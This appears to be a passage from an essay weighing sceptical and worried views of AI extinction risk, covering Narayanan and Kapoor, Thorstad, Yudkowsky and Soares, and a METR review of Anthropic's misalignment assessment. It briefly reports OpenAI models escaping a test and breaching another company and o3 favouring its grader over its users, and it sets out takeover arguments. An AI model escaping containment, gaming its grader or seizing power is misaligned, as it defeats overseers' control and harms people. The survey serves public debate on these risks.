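Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and with people in charge. A company can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to reorganise its work, satisfy regulators and find out what goes wrong. This usually takes longer for more dangerous uses, which gives people time to notice faults.

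They apply this to the machine that ruins the world because it takes an order too literally. A system that interpreted orders so badly would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. They also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep automatic cut-offs. Defenders can use AI too. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of accident and misuse than concentrate on preventing one imagined disaster.

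Robots fit this account well. Driverless taxis needed years of testing on city roads, and humanoids still do little useful work. But slow adoption protects people only from systems that need permission to act, and the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and breached another company did harm before anyone had put them to use.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or tested theory to use, so they rely on their own judgment, which nobody can check on events of this kind.

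Thorstad argues that the case for high risk is too weak to support the conclusions people draw from it. Many of the arguments depend on a machine that improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he replies that discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. AI systems might supply the extra researchers, but Thorstad wants evidence that they would do so fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. He also observes that when critics examine one route to extinction and find it unlikely, the discussion tends to move to another that is harder to examine.

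Other critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, question how much attention extinction deserves when AI is already doing harm. This argument about priorities could be right even if the probability of extinction were high. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that such criticism gets much more coverage in the media than in academic journals.

### The worriers' case

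Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a machine better than humanity at almost every mental task, every person on Earth will die. They do not predict that someone will build one, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to prevent it.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that engineers train a model's behaviour but do not write its goals, so those goals may match the training only loosely. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would similarly pursue strange goals that its makers never intended, and that very few of these would be best achieved by keeping people alive.

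They then argue that it would win. A beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. People would also get only one attempt at controlling it, because methods that engineers had tested on weaker machines would have to work the first time on a machine that could kill everyone if they failed.

The tests on OpenAI's o3 give some support to the claim about training, because the model came to favor its grader over the people it was supposed to serve. They fall far short of showing that nearly all such aims would be fatal to people, and Gallow's work on randomly chosen desires supports that idea only weakly. The chess comparison also overlooks that a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas a new AI system would start without an army, in a world where people own the power stations. It might overcome that handicap, but explaining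 how requires a separate argument.

### What they answer each other

Sceptics argue that we can learn from small failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a weak machine's good behaviour is poor evidence about a strong one, because the weak one would gain nothing by rebelling. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this argument depends on a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable, which is unlike the way people develop and adopt technology. Cappelen and his co-authors add that stories of survival can be as speculative as stories of doom, so sceptics need to explain what would save us. That is fair, but people who fear catastrophe still need to defend the steps in their own argument.

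Some members of the two camps have found common ground. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect superhuman AI soon. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until machines can do nearly everything people can, and that such machines would not be a normal technology if they arrived within a few years. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagree, mostly about how soon such machines will come, if they come at all.

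In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from a popular series of podcast interviews into premises and compare them, and found a similar pattern. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today and on how terrible extinction would be. But LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and new methods to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of faults for a century or more. These are claims about causes and the future, so evidence could in principle settle them. However, earlier efforts that involved months of discussion between the two camps produced little agreement.

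### The risk from today's systems

Forecasts for 2100 don't measure how dangerous AI is now. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models was low. The evaluation group METR reviewed that judgment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

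METR examined actual systems and internal evidence, so its opinion about the present deserves more weight than a poll about the distant future. But that opinion is less comforting than the word "low" suggests, because it depends partly on models' limited capability, and AI companies are spending vast sums to make them more capable. If safeguards and training do not improve at least as fast as capability, the same review of a later model could reach a different conclusion.

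### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The extreme estimates are the easiest to doubt, because they leave almost no room for error. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a risk of 0.00002%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 2,500 times the sceptic's figure. The same doubt applies to very high estimates. If an argument for 99.99% has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the overall risk falls to about 90%, which is still frightening but leaves roughly a 10% chance of survival.

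Most of the medians in surveys and tournaments lie between 1% and 12%. The forecasters read each other's work and define the disaster differently, so their estimates are not independent measurements of the same thing. They also have no record of predicting anything similar. A government can't use their figures to determine whether the true risk is 2% or 10%, and would have little basis for a policy that made sense at only one of those levels. The figures do show that many informed people, including some who are paid to be accurate, have thought about the danger and do not consider it negligible.

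Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody should treat such a number as a measurement, but ignoring it amounts to choosing zero, which has even less support. The conditional forecasts are the most useful because they show what the danger depends on. The panel's estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, and people can observe the pace long before then.
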